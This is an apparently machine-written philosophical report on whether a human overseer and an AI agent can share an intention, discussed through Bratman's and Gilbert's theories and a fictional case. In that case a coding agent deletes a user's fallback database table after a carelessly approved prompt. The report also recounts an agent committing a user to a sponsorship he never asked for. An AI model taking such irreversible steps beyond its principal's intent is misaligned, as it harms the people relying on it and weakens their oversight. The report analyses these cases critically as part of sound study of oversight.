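# When a human overseeing an AI agent shares its intentions

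## What supervising an agent involves, and what sharing an intention means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools to run code, edit files, search the web or send messages. Its overseer is the person responsible for it while it works, often the person who gave it the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when a risk requires it.

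That definition describes control, but people who build agents often describe something closer to partnership. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if an agent strays from "the plan you both agreed to". Since at least the late 1980s, philosophers have argued over what must be true of two parties for such a phrase to be literally correct. They use the term "shared intention" for whatever makes it true that "we intend to do this", as opposed to each of us intending it separately. This report examines whether an overseer and an agent ever share an intention, and what the answer means for the design of oversight.

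### A session from request to result

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft, and its designers illustrate it with an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. She types her request, and if anything is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then writes a plan, a list of steps in ordinary language, which she can edit (to correct the booking link, say) and must accept before the agent goes further. The agent then operates a web browser while she watches. She can take over the browser to pick a different seat and then hand it back. The agent asks her to enter her payment details and approve the booking, and at the end she can go back through its actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

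Coding agents follow much the same course. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's coding agent gathers context, acts and checks the result in a loop, sometimes through dozens of actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides any such run into specification, action and inspection. The overseer takes part in four main ways across these phases.

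One form of supervision is the permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse a single action. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Automated checks have now replaced this mode as the usual default. With these prompts, the overseer sees one command at a time, often in the middle of other work.

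Plan review lets the overseer accept, change or reject a whole course of action before it starts. In Claude Code she can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but check each edit, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor. xAI's *Plan Mode* offers a similar step in another coding agent, and the company recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact changes. Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons for reviewing early. Correcting a misunderstanding is easier before an hour of work than after it, and the overseer may know something about the method that the request left out. For example, a user may clearly ask for a laptop charger without mentioning that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it, and the agent may go to Amazon instead.

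The agent can also ask the overseer questions while it works, and designers have to decide how often it should. Mozannar and colleagues told their agent to interrupt as little as possible, asking for clarification or help only after other parts of the system had failed at the step. They chose this rule through informal trials because they had no clear signal of when an interruption is worthwhile. Under any such rule, an agent will not ask about an ambiguity it has not detected.

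Finally, the overseer can interrupt. In Claude Code, she can press one key to cancel the running action, or type a correction, which the agent reads after its current actions finish and before its next step. Either way, she has to be watching and notice the problem in time. Some mistakes can be undone afterwards because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these copies don't cover actions on databases and other remote systems.

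### Maya and the customer table

The following example is fictional, and later sections return to it. Maya asks a coding agent to move a customer table to a new database. She means to keep the old copy until Friday in case something is missing, but she does not put this in her request. The agent plans to copy the rows, compare the counts, point the application at the new database and delete the old copy at once. Maya has not asked to see the plan. The agent requests permission for steps as it works, and she approves each request. She approves the deletion of the old table without reading the prompt, and the agent deletes it by Tuesday afternoon.

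Any of the four ways of taking part might have saved the table. A plan review would have shown Maya the deletion as one of four steps, while she was thinking about the job as a whole. If the agent had asked whether to keep the old copy, she could have settled the matter with one word. She could also have interrupted at any time before the command ran. The case is awkward because the permission prompt did reach her, and she approved it. Users approve 97% of such prompts in Claude Code, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent did nothing that she had refused. Yet it would be odd to say that Maya and the agent intended to delete the table on Tuesday, and much less odd to say that they intended to move it. Explaining why requires an account of what intending is.

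### What an intention does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes three forms of intention. Maya intends to keep the old copy until Friday, which is an intention for the future; she types her request with the intention of getting the table moved; and she presses the approve key intentionally. Most philosophers now take intending to be a state of mind and explain intentional action in terms of it, while a minority who follow Elizabeth Anscombe start from the action instead.

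The majority view draws heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who asks what intentions do for the people who have them. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) uses the example of his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has formed it, he treats the matter as settled and stops weighing whether to go. He then has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and his plan will be incoherent if he never does. The intention also combines with his other intentions to rule options out. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine before he compares prices. He then chooses between a cab and a bus.

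The intention also normally controls what he does when the time comes, so at six o'clock he tries to get a cab. He also tends not to reconsider it. He can change his mind if circumstances change, but people would gain little from planning if they reopened every plan at every new piece of information. According to Bratman, people need intentions because they often lack time to deliberate when the moment to act arrives, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

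An intention is therefore more than a strong desire. Maya may want the storage space back today and also want a safety copy until Friday, as people often have conflicting wants. But she cannot rationally *intend* both to delete the copy today and to keep it until Friday. Once she intends to keep it, she has decided the question, has further details to work out, such as who may still write to the old table in the meantime, and must rule out any plan that removes the copy sooner. Her intention ruled out the agent's last step, and she would have rejected that step had she considered it. But her intention guided only her own thinking, and she was not thinking about the prompt.

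### Side by side and together

The usual starting point for explaining what makes an intention shared is a case from John Searle's essay *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), which Ludwig (2007) quotes at length in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. People are picnicking in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each intends to reach the shelter, and none of these intentions depends on anyone else's. Suppose instead that the people are dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography has them all converge on the same spot. Their movements may be identical to the picnickers', but the dancers are doing something together, while the picnickers perform separate acts that happen to end in the same place.

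Since the movements match, Searle says the difference lies in what the participants intend. A dancer runs to the shelter as her part of something *we* are doing. Searle calls this a we-intention and holds that no sum of individual intentions adds up to one. The publisher's summary of his essay calls such intentions "primitive phenomena." Yet a we-intention exists in one person's mind, and she can have it even when she is wrong about everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of a man who thinks he is helping a driver push a stalled car, when the driver is only stretching his calves before a run. The helper has the we-intention, but nobody shares it. Maya could likewise sincerely think "we are moving the table," and we could infer nothing about the agent from that.

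*Joint Action* (Butterfill, 2016) shows that simpler ways of distinguishing acting together from acting in parallel do not work. Coordination is not enough, because two strangers who happen to cycle side by side must coordinate to avoid a crash, just as two sisters riding to school together must. It is also not enough for each party to intend that the two of them do something. Two strangers standing in the aisle of an aeroplane might each want the aisle blocked, see that the other is not about to move, and intend that the two of them block it. They are not acting together, because each is using the other as an obstacle.

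With these cases in hand, three relations that are easy to confuse in supervised work come apart.

Having the *same goal* is the weakest. Suppose a colleague who doesn't know about Maya's request has written a script to copy the same table to the same new database. Maya and the colleague want the same outcome, but they are not acting together. Neither are Butterfill's two rival hunters, who wound the same deer, each unaware of the other, and between them kill it. People can also share an intention without sharing further goals. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together while each side rejects the other's reasons for wanting it.

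An agent that *serves* Maya's goal has a closer relation to her. It moves the customer table because she asked, and if she had named the supplier table, it would have moved that one instead. Its actions depend on her request, but she need not adjust her plans to the agent's. The service can also be partial. In the same session, the agent moved the table as she wanted and defeated her aim of having something to fall back on.

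If Maya and the agent *shared an intention*, "we are moving the table" would be true of them in the same sense as when the dancers say "we". Theories differ on what that requires, but most require each party to treat the other's plans as a constraint on its own. The agent would then take Friday into account because it was part of its partner's plans, and the two of them would have to resolve any conflict between Friday and the deletion together. That didn't happen with the old copy, but whether they shared an intention to move the table is still an open question.

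### Why the difference matters

Trust is the most immediate reason. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which leads users to delegate more and check less. Agents adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of context over a long exchange, as a partner would. Yao bases the claim about users on older research into people's reliance on automated advice, so applying it to agents is partly an extrapolation. It does fit Maya's case, though. If she thinks the agent shares her plan, she has a reason not to read the prompt, because she would expect a partner to tell her that the old copy was about to be lost.

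Responsibility is harder to settle. Yao discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and woke to find that it had agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship on his behalf. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a shared plan about means or something the agent chose without asking him. Maya's agent did ask her to approve the deletion. If her keystroke made the deletion part of a shared plan, much of the blame is hers. Otherwise, she may be in the position Gaube and colleagues warn about, where poorly designed oversight makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

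This matters for safety because it affects what an overseer can leave unsaid. A manager who delegates to a person relies on training, workplace habits and being able to ask whether the person sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that none of these channels is reliable with an AI agent, so the overseer must state her wider plans and values explicitly before the work begins. Stating them once may not be enough. In long sessions, for example, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary. Anthropic cautions that detailed early instructions can be lost and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. Even if Maya had mentioned Friday in her first message, the condition might have disappeared before the agent reached the deletion. A colleague can forget too, but one who had made Friday part of her own plan would have arranged the rest of the work around it.

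This report examines four positions on the relation between Maya and her agent. Bratman holds that two parties share an intention when each intends that they do something together, through plans that fit together, and each adjusts to the other as they go. Margaret Gilbert holds that they must make a joint commitment, which neither can end without the other's agreement. A third view is that people can act together under one party's direction, so Maya's authority to command and stop the agent need not rule out a joint action. The fourth, represented by Baum and colleagues, is that good oversight requires no shared intention, only that the agent's behaviour respond to the overseer's reasons and that some person be answerable for what it does.

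## Shared intention as two plans that fit together

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) builds shared intention only from ordinary intentions, like Maya's intention to keep the old copy until Friday. He posits neither a group mind nor Searle's special attitude of we-intending. He imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger happens to walk beside them at much the same pace. What do the friends have with each other that neither has with the stranger?

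One answer, from game theory, applies as much to each friend and the stranger as it does to the two friends. It is that each person does what he thinks is best, given what the other is doing, and both know this. All three fit this description because they adjust their steps to avoid a collision. The stranger may even want to hold the friends up, and walk along peacefully only because he sees no way to do it.

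Bratman answers that the friends share an intention to walk together, and he gives such an intention three jobs. Shapiro (2011) illustrates them in *Massively Shared Agency* with a married couple cooking dinner. Their shared intention coordinates what they do, so that each cooks a different part of the meal. It coordinates their planning, so that he plans to buy the vegetables once he knows that she isn't planning to. It also frames their bargaining, so that if they disagree about the food, they argue about tonight's dinner and not tomorrow's breakfast. Bratman looks for a set of individual intentions that would do all three jobs if the people who have them are rational in the ordinary sense that they keep their plans consistent and find means to their ends.

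### Building the account

First, each party must intend *that we J*, where J is whatever they do together. Shapiro explains why it isn't enough for each to intend only their own part. Suppose he intends only to make a side dish and his wife intends only to bake a cake. Neither is then under any pressure to cook the main course. But if each intends that they cook dinner, the missing course is a problem for both.

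This looks circular, because the idea of doing something together now appears inside the intentions that are supposed to explain it. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, avoids the circle by reading J neutrally. On this reading, "travelling together to Boston" covers even two people who merely take the same plane, and the other conditions have to distinguish acting together from cases like that. Bratman also rejects the claim that people can intend only their own actions. For example, a parent can intend that their son tidy his room (*Two Objections to Bratman*, lecture slides).

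Two people could both intend that they go for a walk, however, and each plan to bring it about by forcing the other to go. Bratman calls this the mafia sense of "we are going for a walk". He therefore requires the two intentions to *interlock*: each party intends that they J partly by way of the other's intention that they J. This requirement also excludes some cases that involve no force. Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, describes four neighbours around a courtyard who have all picked the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise at six with their windows open, and each intends that the four of them sing it together, by joining in. None of them realises that the others know this too. They do sing it together, but not intentionally, because each treats the other voices as something that will be there anyway.

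Interlocking intentions still leave room for trickery. I may intend that we go to New York partly because you intend it too, while planning to trick you into taking the train when you mean to drive. In Shapiro's kitchen example, one cook thinks they should deglaze the pan with water, but the other secretly fills her measuring cup with wine. When she pours it in, they have cooked the dinner through her action, but not in the way she planned. Each party must therefore intend that they J by way of subplans that *mesh*, meaning that the parties could carry out all of them together. The subplans don't have to be identical or complete, but it isn't enough that they happen to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that parties who would do nothing about a clash lack the cooperative attitude Bratman has in mind. If one of us plans to paint the house green all over and the other purple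 all over, we have to be disposed to sort it out.

A willingness to help comes with these intentions. Your part in the trip is part of what I intend, so if I know you can't manage your luggage, I have the same sort of reason to carry it as I have to pack my own. Bratman requires only a minimal willingness, and I may decline to help when it would be too much of a burden.

The intentions must also be *interdependent*: each party goes on intending the joint activity if, and only if, the other does. Bratman reasons that I can sensibly intend what *we* will do only if I believe that my intention and yours sustain each other, and he doesn't want a shared intention to rest on a false belief. He gives three reasons why the belief might be true. The trip may be no fun alone, each traveller may need the other's help to board the plane, or they may have exchanged promises. Neither needs to have formed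 the intention because of the other. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, observes that either party can end the shared intention at will by dropping their own, which Gilbert's theory does not allow.

All of this has to be *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two people when they both know it, and the fact and their knowledge of it are out in the open, so that each can also know that the other knows, and so on. Bratman doesn't settle on an exact analysis. He includes the condition because people who share an intention use it as a starting point for further planning. For example, two people can sensibly discuss whether to drive or take the train only if they know they are both going. His 2022 wording is a little weaker, requiring that the intentions be accessible to each party on the evidence.

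The conditions so far concern what the parties have in mind. To act together, they must also carry out the intention through *mutual responsiveness*, each adjusting plans and actions to the other's in a way that keeps the joint activity on course. Two soldiers trying to kill each other respond closely to what the other does, but their responses don't serve anything they both intend. Shapiro describes Bratman's case of "prepackaged cooperation", in which two singers agree on the timing of a duet and then each comes in by looking at a watch instead of listening. Although they planned the duet together, the singing is not a shared activity because they don't respond to each other during it.

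In his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, Bratman gathers the conditions into a formal statement, which Ludwig sets out. The first condition combines the joint aim, the interlocking and the mesh. The parties must also believe that they will succeed if their intentions persist, and that these intentions are interdependent. The interdependence must be real, and all of this must be common knowledge. Together these conditions are enough for a shared intention. Mutual responsiveness then links the shared intention to the joint action.

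### What a missing condition proves

Bratman claims only that the conditions in his 2014 version are enough for shared intention. In 1992 he had presented his conditions as necessary too, but according to the lecture notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, he withdrew that claim in 1997, when he allowed that shared intention might take more than one form. He wants to show that people who can plan in the ordinary way need no fundamentally new ingredient to act together, and he can show that without necessary conditions.

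Two parties who meet every condition share an intention, but those who miss one may still share an intention in some other form. Bratman adds that different psychological mechanisms could serve the same function in practice. People rarely think in terms as convoluted as "I intend that we travel by way of your intention that we travel". He suggests that these contents may be implicit in how someone is disposed to react, for instance with an "oh darn it!" when she realises she has let her partner down.

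Ludwig accepts most of the theory but thinks a good part of it is dispensable. He imagines people trying to do something together when the stakes are high. Each thinks success is unlikely and doubts that the others would drop out if he did, and in fact they would carry on. These people lack the required beliefs, interdependence and common knowledge, yet if they all hold to their intentions and succeed, they surely did it together intentionally. Ludwig concedes that the conditions are still sufficient with the extra ones included, but they would also be sufficient if we added that everyone wears an orange hat. He grants that the extra conditions, unlike the hats, make a shared intention more stable.

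Ludwig also thinks that requiring subplans to mesh fully is too strict. Suppose Sue and Jake agree to paint a house together, each doing half and working clockwise from opposite sides. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts some way past the point Sue had in mind. Each paints until reaching the other's starting point. Their subplans don't fit, but they still paint the house together. Ludwig concludes that a shared intention must allow some margin for error, though he admits it's hard to say how much.

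If he is right, some of the conditions matter more than others. Two parties who lack common knowledge may still share an intention, though a fragile one. But if one party doesn't intend to go by way of the other's intention at all, it is much harder to see what intention they could share.

### Maya's session, tested twice

Let J be moving the customer table. Suppose for now that the agent's plan and its steady pursuit of that plan can count as intentions. In the original session, Maya never mentions Friday or sees the plan, and she approves the deletion without reading it.

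In another version of the story, Maya asks to see the plan before any work starts, notices the deletion, and explains that she wants the old copy as a fallback until Friday. The agent asks whether anyone will still be writing to the old table. She hadn't thought of that, and asks the agent to make it read-only. The agent revises the plan so that it will delete the old copy on Friday, once she has confirmed that nothing is missing. She approves the revised plan.

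| Condition | Unread prompt: Maya | Unread prompt: agent | Amended plan: Maya | Amended plan: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intends that they move the table | Met, loosely: she wants the move done with the agent | Granted for the test | Met | Granted for the test |
| By way of the other's intention | Met: she relies on the agent's pursuit of the task | Fails at the deletion: any keypress will do | Met | Closer: the last step waits for her decision |
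| Subplans meant to mesh | Doubtful: she would object to a clash but does nothing to find one | Fails: it sets a deletion date without asking about her plans | Met | Met on the points they discussed |
| Interdependence | Met: they can't move it together if the agent stops | Partly met: it stops if she cancels, but misses a silent change of mind | Met | Partly met, for the same reason |
| Common knowledge | Doubtful: the deletion is on her screen, but she doesn't know of it | Fails: it has no way to know about Friday | Met | Met while the plan stays in its working record |
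| Mutual responsiveness | Fails: her approvals don't depend on what the steps are | Partly met: it responds to approvals, not to her plans | Met in planning; afterwards only if she keeps following | Met in planning; afterwards only if it raises surprises |

In the original session, the interlocking fails on the agent's side because of how the permission prompt works. The agent needs Maya to press a key before it can delete the table, and the command runs whether she presses it out of conviction or habit. She isn't being coerced, since she is free to refuse. But her agent treats a careless approval as permission, whereas an agent that carried out the step by way of her *intention* would have to treat it as a problem.

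It is harder to judge whether Maya intended the plans to mesh. She would have objected at once if she had noticed the clash, and on Bratman's view that disposition can be enough for an implicit intention. But a person who intends something is also under pressure to find the means to do it. If Maya intended her plans and the agent's to fit, she had a reason to find out what the agent's plans were, and she could have done so by reading the prompt in front of her. The story leaves open whether she had the intention and failed to act on it or never quite had it, and many real approvals must be unclear in the same way.

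A permission prompt shows the overseer something about the agent's plan but shows the agent almost nothing about the overseer's. Common knowledge doesn't have to extend to every detail of each other's subplans. Friends on their way to Boston need not know what is in each other's bags, but they do have to know that each means to fit in with the other. Under the 2022 wording, one might argue that the prompt made the agent's side accessible to Maya, whether or not she read it. The same argument doesn't work for Maya's side, because nothing she typed mentioned Friday. Her approval even gave the agent false evidence that their plans agreed.

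The amended plan does much better, mainly because information now passes in both directions. The agent learns about Friday, and Maya learns from its question that she had left something out. This is the planning and bargaining that a shared intention is supposed to organise. If she then approves the plan and goes to lunch while the agent works through the list, they have shared the planning but not the execution, like the singers with their watches. If the copied table turns out to be forty rows short, and the agent raises this with her and they change the plan, they are moving the table together in Bratman's sense. If the agent instead picks a remedy and carries on, they are following an agreement they made earlier.

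The comparison also helps explain why it seemed odder to say that Maya and the agent intended Tuesday's deletion than that they intended the move. Only the agent planned to delete the old copy on Tuesday, but both were pursuing the move, and it succeeded. If Ludwig's margin for error applies, one conflict over means need not rule out a shared intention to reach the end, just as Jake's wrong starting point didn't stop him and Sue from painting the house together. However, the comparison understates the harm the agent did, because Maya lost her fallback, while Sue only had to do a little extra painting.

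### Who settles what

A more basic objection concerns whether two parties can each intend what *they* will do. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, starts by distinguishing aiming at something from intending it. A scholar can apply for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year. Because other people will decide, she can aim at both while knowing that she can't have both. But she can't intend to get both, and she probably can't intend to get either, since neither is up to her. To intend something is to settle it. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, separates two senses of settling: an intention settles a question in a person's mind, and it tends to settle it in the world by leading her to act.

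You and I are about to lift a heavy sofa together. If I intend that *we* lift it, I seem to settle what you will do as well as what I will do, but I haven't settled your part if it is still up to you. If you also intend that we lift it, each of us claims to have decided the whole matter, which Velleman says calls for "more discretion than there is to go around". One person, such as a boss or a commanding officer, can intend what a group will do if the others will do whatever he tells them, but then the intention is his alone. For Velleman, sharing an intention means that each party takes an equal part in forming and maintaining it.

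Bratman replies that a person can intend something that depends on factors outside her control if she can reliably predict them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to work on his tan at the beach. He doesn't control the weather, but he can form the intention if he has good reason to expect sunshine. A partner is better placed than the sunbather, because her own intention affects the outcome. Bratman argues that if the two intentions are interdependent, so that each party will continue as long as the other does, each can be confident that her own intention will help to keep the other's in place, and that the two together will lead to the action. Each then settles the matter partly through the other's decision, which remains the other's to make. Velleman left the objection in his paper because Bratman had quoted and discussed it, but added in a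 footnote that Bratman had refuted it.

Roth (2014) is less satisfied. *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* describes a case in which you want a friend to come to a demonstration that he would never get round to joining by himself. You suggest lunch downtown and a film later, knowing that this will leave a couple of free hours near the march, and you correctly predict that he will join in. You have not forced him to do anything, and you may have done nothing wrong. But you were managing him when you formed your intention, and it is doubtful that the two of you went to the protest as partners.

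Roth also argues that if your intention depends on mine, I can't predict that you will hold to yours without predicting that I will have mine, which leaves me nothing to decide. He directs both arguments at a simple version of the reply and grants that Bratman's subtler version escapes them. Alonso would loosen the requirement in another way, asking only that a person rely on her intention being effective, which she might do without firmly believing that it will be.

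In supervised work, one side can have almost all the discretion. Suppose that Maya reads every step and must approve it. The agent chooses what to propose, but she decides whether anything happens. Like Velleman's commanding officer, she can intend that "we" move the table, and the intention looks like hers alone. For Bratman's reply to restore the agent's share, the agent would have to be able to predict that she will go along. That prediction would seldom be wrong, since users of Claude Code approve the great majority of its prompts, but it would only be about which key she will press. Bratman's reply requires each party to expect that the other will *intend* the joint action, partly as a result of her own intention. An agent that plans around its overseer's habit of approving is more like the friend who arranged the lunch.

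With blanket approval, the positions are nearly reversed. Maya has decided that the table will move, and the agent decides how. She can still intend that they move it if she has good reason to expect the agent to choose means she would accept. On Tuesday she had no such reason when it came to the old copy, because she had told the agent nothing that would help it work out what she would accept. Whether her keypress still makes the deletion something she intended is a further question about approval.

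The amended plan divides the discretion more evenly. Maya relies on the agent to leave the old copy alone until Friday, and the agent relies on her, in its last step, to check the new table and give an answer. Each has a reason to expect a suitable result from the other. The number of prompts she answers matters much less here than whether those expectations are well founded. Whether hers are depends on how reliably the agent keeps to a plan it has accepted.

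### Duets and conducted orchestras

Bratman developed his theory for "modest sociality", meaning small-scale shared activity in which neither party has authority to direct the other. He includes singing a duet, friends walking together and having a conversation, but excludes an orchestra with a conductor, a school trip led by a teacher and an exchange in which a language teacher guides a beginner. Smith notes that the 2014 book also sets aside groups that belong to a legal institution and groups whose members change over time. Bratman has since begun to extend the theory to institutions in a 2022 book, reviewed by Roth (2023).

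Maya and her agent are closer to the conductor and the orchestra than to two singers in a duet, because she may tell the agent what to do next, overrule its plan or give it another task, and it has no such authority over her. She can settle a disagreement by deciding, while singers who disagree about the tempo have to work it out between them. Her power to stop the work doesn't set her apart, since either singer can also walk off and end the shared intention.

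Bratman sets aside the case of a conducted orchestra without denying that its members share an intention. This leaves open several questions that matter for oversight, including whether Maya can make two plans mesh by giving an order or whether both sides need some willingness to adjust, and how one-sided the responsiveness can be before it stops being mutual. Velleman's demand for equal participation seems to exclude her case altogether, while Shapiro argues that the theory can accommodate authority with a few revisions. Bratman's own claim covers only parties of equal standing, so even if the amended session met every condition in the table, he has not said that this would be enough for Maya and her agent to share an intention.

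## Shared intention as a joint commitment

On Bratman's theory, either party can end a shared intention by dropping their half of it. Margaret Gilbert thinks this misses something that anyone who has walked with a friend understands. In *Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990), Sue Jones is out by herself when Jack Smith, whom she would like to know better, begins to walk a foot away from her. So far they are only walking near each other. Then Jack coughs and asks whether she is Sue Jones and whether she would mind his joining her. She says she would like some company, and from then on they are out for a walk together.

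Suppose Jack now draws ahead without noticing. Both of them know that Sue is entitled to call out impatiently, or to catch up and tell him that he'll have to slow down, even if she is too shy to do either. Gilbert infers that Jack and Sue each have an obligation to the other to notice such a gap and do something about it.

Gilbert explains these obligations by a *joint commitment*. Someone who decides something alone commits only herself, and she can undo the commitment by changing her mind. People make a joint commitment together, and it binds all of them at once. Each must openly express readiness to be committed along with the other, and this must be common knowledge between them. Jack's question and Sue's answer met both conditions. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) defines shared intention as a joint commitment. Two people share an intention to go for a walk exactly when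 they are jointly committed to intend the walk "as a body". This commits them to act, as far as they can, as a single body with that intention would. Gilbert calls such people a "plural subject", by which she means only that they are jointly committed.

Jack and Sue made the commitment together, so each has helped to settle what both of them should do. Each can therefore demand the other's part as something owed, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert gives the example of Queenie and Rom, who are walking to the shops when Queenie stops and announces that she isn't going any further. She is able to stop, and may even have good reason to, but Rom will think that she can't just decide that. If she asked why not, he could answer that they are on their way to the shops. If she had asked whether he minded, he could have let her off. Under this requirement, which Gilbert calls *concurrence*,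 each party needs the others' agreement to leave or change the plan without fault, unless they have some special understanding.

### Why matching intentions are not enough

Gilbert argues for joint commitment by first trying to explain walking together without it. She starts at the moment before Jack speaks and supposes that he and Sue each want to go on walking beside the other. This can't be enough for walking together, because Jack is a well-known recluse and Sue may think he is hoping she'll turn back. Gilbert then supposes that these desires are common knowledge between them. If Jack now draws ahead, he is being careless about something he wants, and Sue may find him inconsiderate. Yet she could hesitate to call out, because nothing has given her a right to interfere with him.

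Telling each other their goals doesn't help, even if each announces an intention to do everything possible to stay together. Sue can then predict that Jack will slow down when she calls. If he doesn't, her prediction was wrong, and she might have a moral complaint that he should have known she would rely on him. Gilbert observes that on a real walk Sue could be much blunter.

The 2009 paper turns this into an argument against Bratman. A personal intention is by nature something a person can drop or change at will, so a structure made only of personal intentions can't explain why Queenie needs Rom's agreement. Intending to do something also doesn't mean owing it to anyone. Bratman can reply that people who lead others to rely on them usually have a moral obligation not to let them down. Gilbert answers that this obligation arises only once somebody has formed expectations, whereas Rom appealed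 to the shared intention itself. Such a moral principle would also show only that Queenie ought to keep walking, not that Rom in particular may demand it as something owed to him.

Gilbert goes further and denies that the parties need matching intentions. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway and puts off telling the other. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is true because the plan is still theirs if they haven't called it off together.

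### The pillager and the lazy plunderer

Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he takes these to be ordinary moral obligations that come from promises, assurances and reliance, and denies that they are part of what a shared intention is. He imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended self-interest, singing together after each has told the other "no obligations". If one singer stops halfway through, she upsets the other's expectation but doesn't violate any entitlement. Bratman credits Daniel Markovitz with observing that such cases resemble employment "at will" under American law, where either side may end the job at any time.

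In a harsher case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bratman's 1999 work, a pillager and a plunderer raid a village together, but the plunderer slacks in his search for loot. Bratman thinks the pillager cannot hold him to account, because the plunderer cannot have an obligation to do his share of a raid that neither of them should be carrying out. Yet the two are plainly raiding the village together, so people can share an intention without such obligations.

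Gilbert replies that Bratman is looking for the wrong kind of obligation. The plunderer has no moral duty to find more loot, and all things considered he ought to stop. But he and the pillager made their commitment together, so the pillager still has the standing to complain if he stops. In her 2021 lecture *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert adds that people in this position shouldn't make such demands or give in to them, but that this doesn't show that they lack the standing to make them. She treats coercion the same way. If you agree to play tennis with me because I threatened to blow up your house, you owe me the game, though you may be justified in not turning up.

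This answer makes her theory consistent with the raid, but it also makes the obligation rather thin. Bratman, borrowing a word from the philosopher Bernard Williams, says the demands people make on each other in such cases are "bluff" unless someone can defend a principle behind them. Gilbert's principle is joint authorship, but the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the concern that joint commitment may only redescribe the obligations it is supposed to explain. It also notes that many people find the rule against withdrawing alone too strong. Roth would keep the idea that partners are committed to each other but let either of them revise the plan alone when circumstances change. Butterfill points out that the theory requires a lot even in simple cases. For two people to share a smile, each would have to know that the other is ready to commit to emulating a single body that intends to share one.

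Gilbert and Bratman disagree because they want a theory of shared intention to explain different things. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman discusses a case from Gilbert's lecture, in which Marta and José agree to walk to the bank. Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway, and José secretly plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Bratman replies that their real intentions explain why the walk will break down, and that a shared intention ought to explain why people's actions fit together. An overseer has reason to care about both joint commitments and an agent's actual intentions. If an agent accepted Maya's Friday condition and then deleted the table on Wednesday, the broken joint commitment would explain why she could complain, but she would have needed to know the agent's actual plans to tell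 whether the table was safe.

### Requests and approvals

Maya's case would count as shared intention under Gilbert's theory only if she and the agent had each expressed readiness to be committed together. Giving someone a task doesn't always involve expressing that readiness. Gilbert describes Isobel telling Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start on the details. Jake and Kirsten now share an intention, although they never made an agreement, but Isobel, who isn't going, doesn't share it with them.

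Maya is more involved than Isobel because Maya will be answering prompts. If she had asked a colleague, "Shall we move the customer table today?" and he had said "Sure", they would have been jointly committed. She could type the same words to an agent and get the same reply. But Gilbert requires each party to be ready for the joint commitment as well as to express readiness, and most people who type a request to an agent are only saying what they want done. They would be surprised to learn that they had bound themselves to see the job through.

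Pressing "approve" on a permission prompt does even less. It removes an obstacle, as a neighbour does when she lets you cut through her garden without joining your walk. Maya also didn't know that the prompt concerned the old table, so her keypress couldn't express readiness for the deletion. If a human colleague had asked her the same question and she had said yes, he might still complain if she later said she hadn't been listening. On Gilbert's theory, he could complain only on the ordinary moral ground that she had misled him.

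An agreed plan comes much closer to a joint commitment. Gilbert treats an agreement as a joint decision, which people reach by explicitly proposing and accepting a course of action. In the amended version of Maya's session, the agent proposed four steps, she objected to one, the agent revised it, and she accepted the result. Two colleagues who did that would have a joint commitment, and neither would be entitled to change the plan without telling the other. The colleague in the agent's role couldn't decide alone to bring the deletion forward to Wednesday to save storage space, and the one in Maya's role would have to check the new table.

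The first of these obligations seems natural when the partner is an agent, but the second is much harder to believe in. Maya may owe it to her employer or the customers to check the new table, yet it sounds odd to say that she owes it to the agent. If she forgot, a reminder from the agent would be useful, but a rebuke would be out of place unless she had come to think of the agent as someone she could let down.

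### Owing and releasing

The agent's side raises similar doubts. When Rom asks Queenie to hurry up, she says "Sorry!" and so accepts that he had the standing to ask. If Maya complains about the lost table, her agent will probably apologise too, and may even explain well what went wrong. But it may not be acknowledging that it owed her anything, because an agent can produce the appropriate words whether or not it can be at fault.

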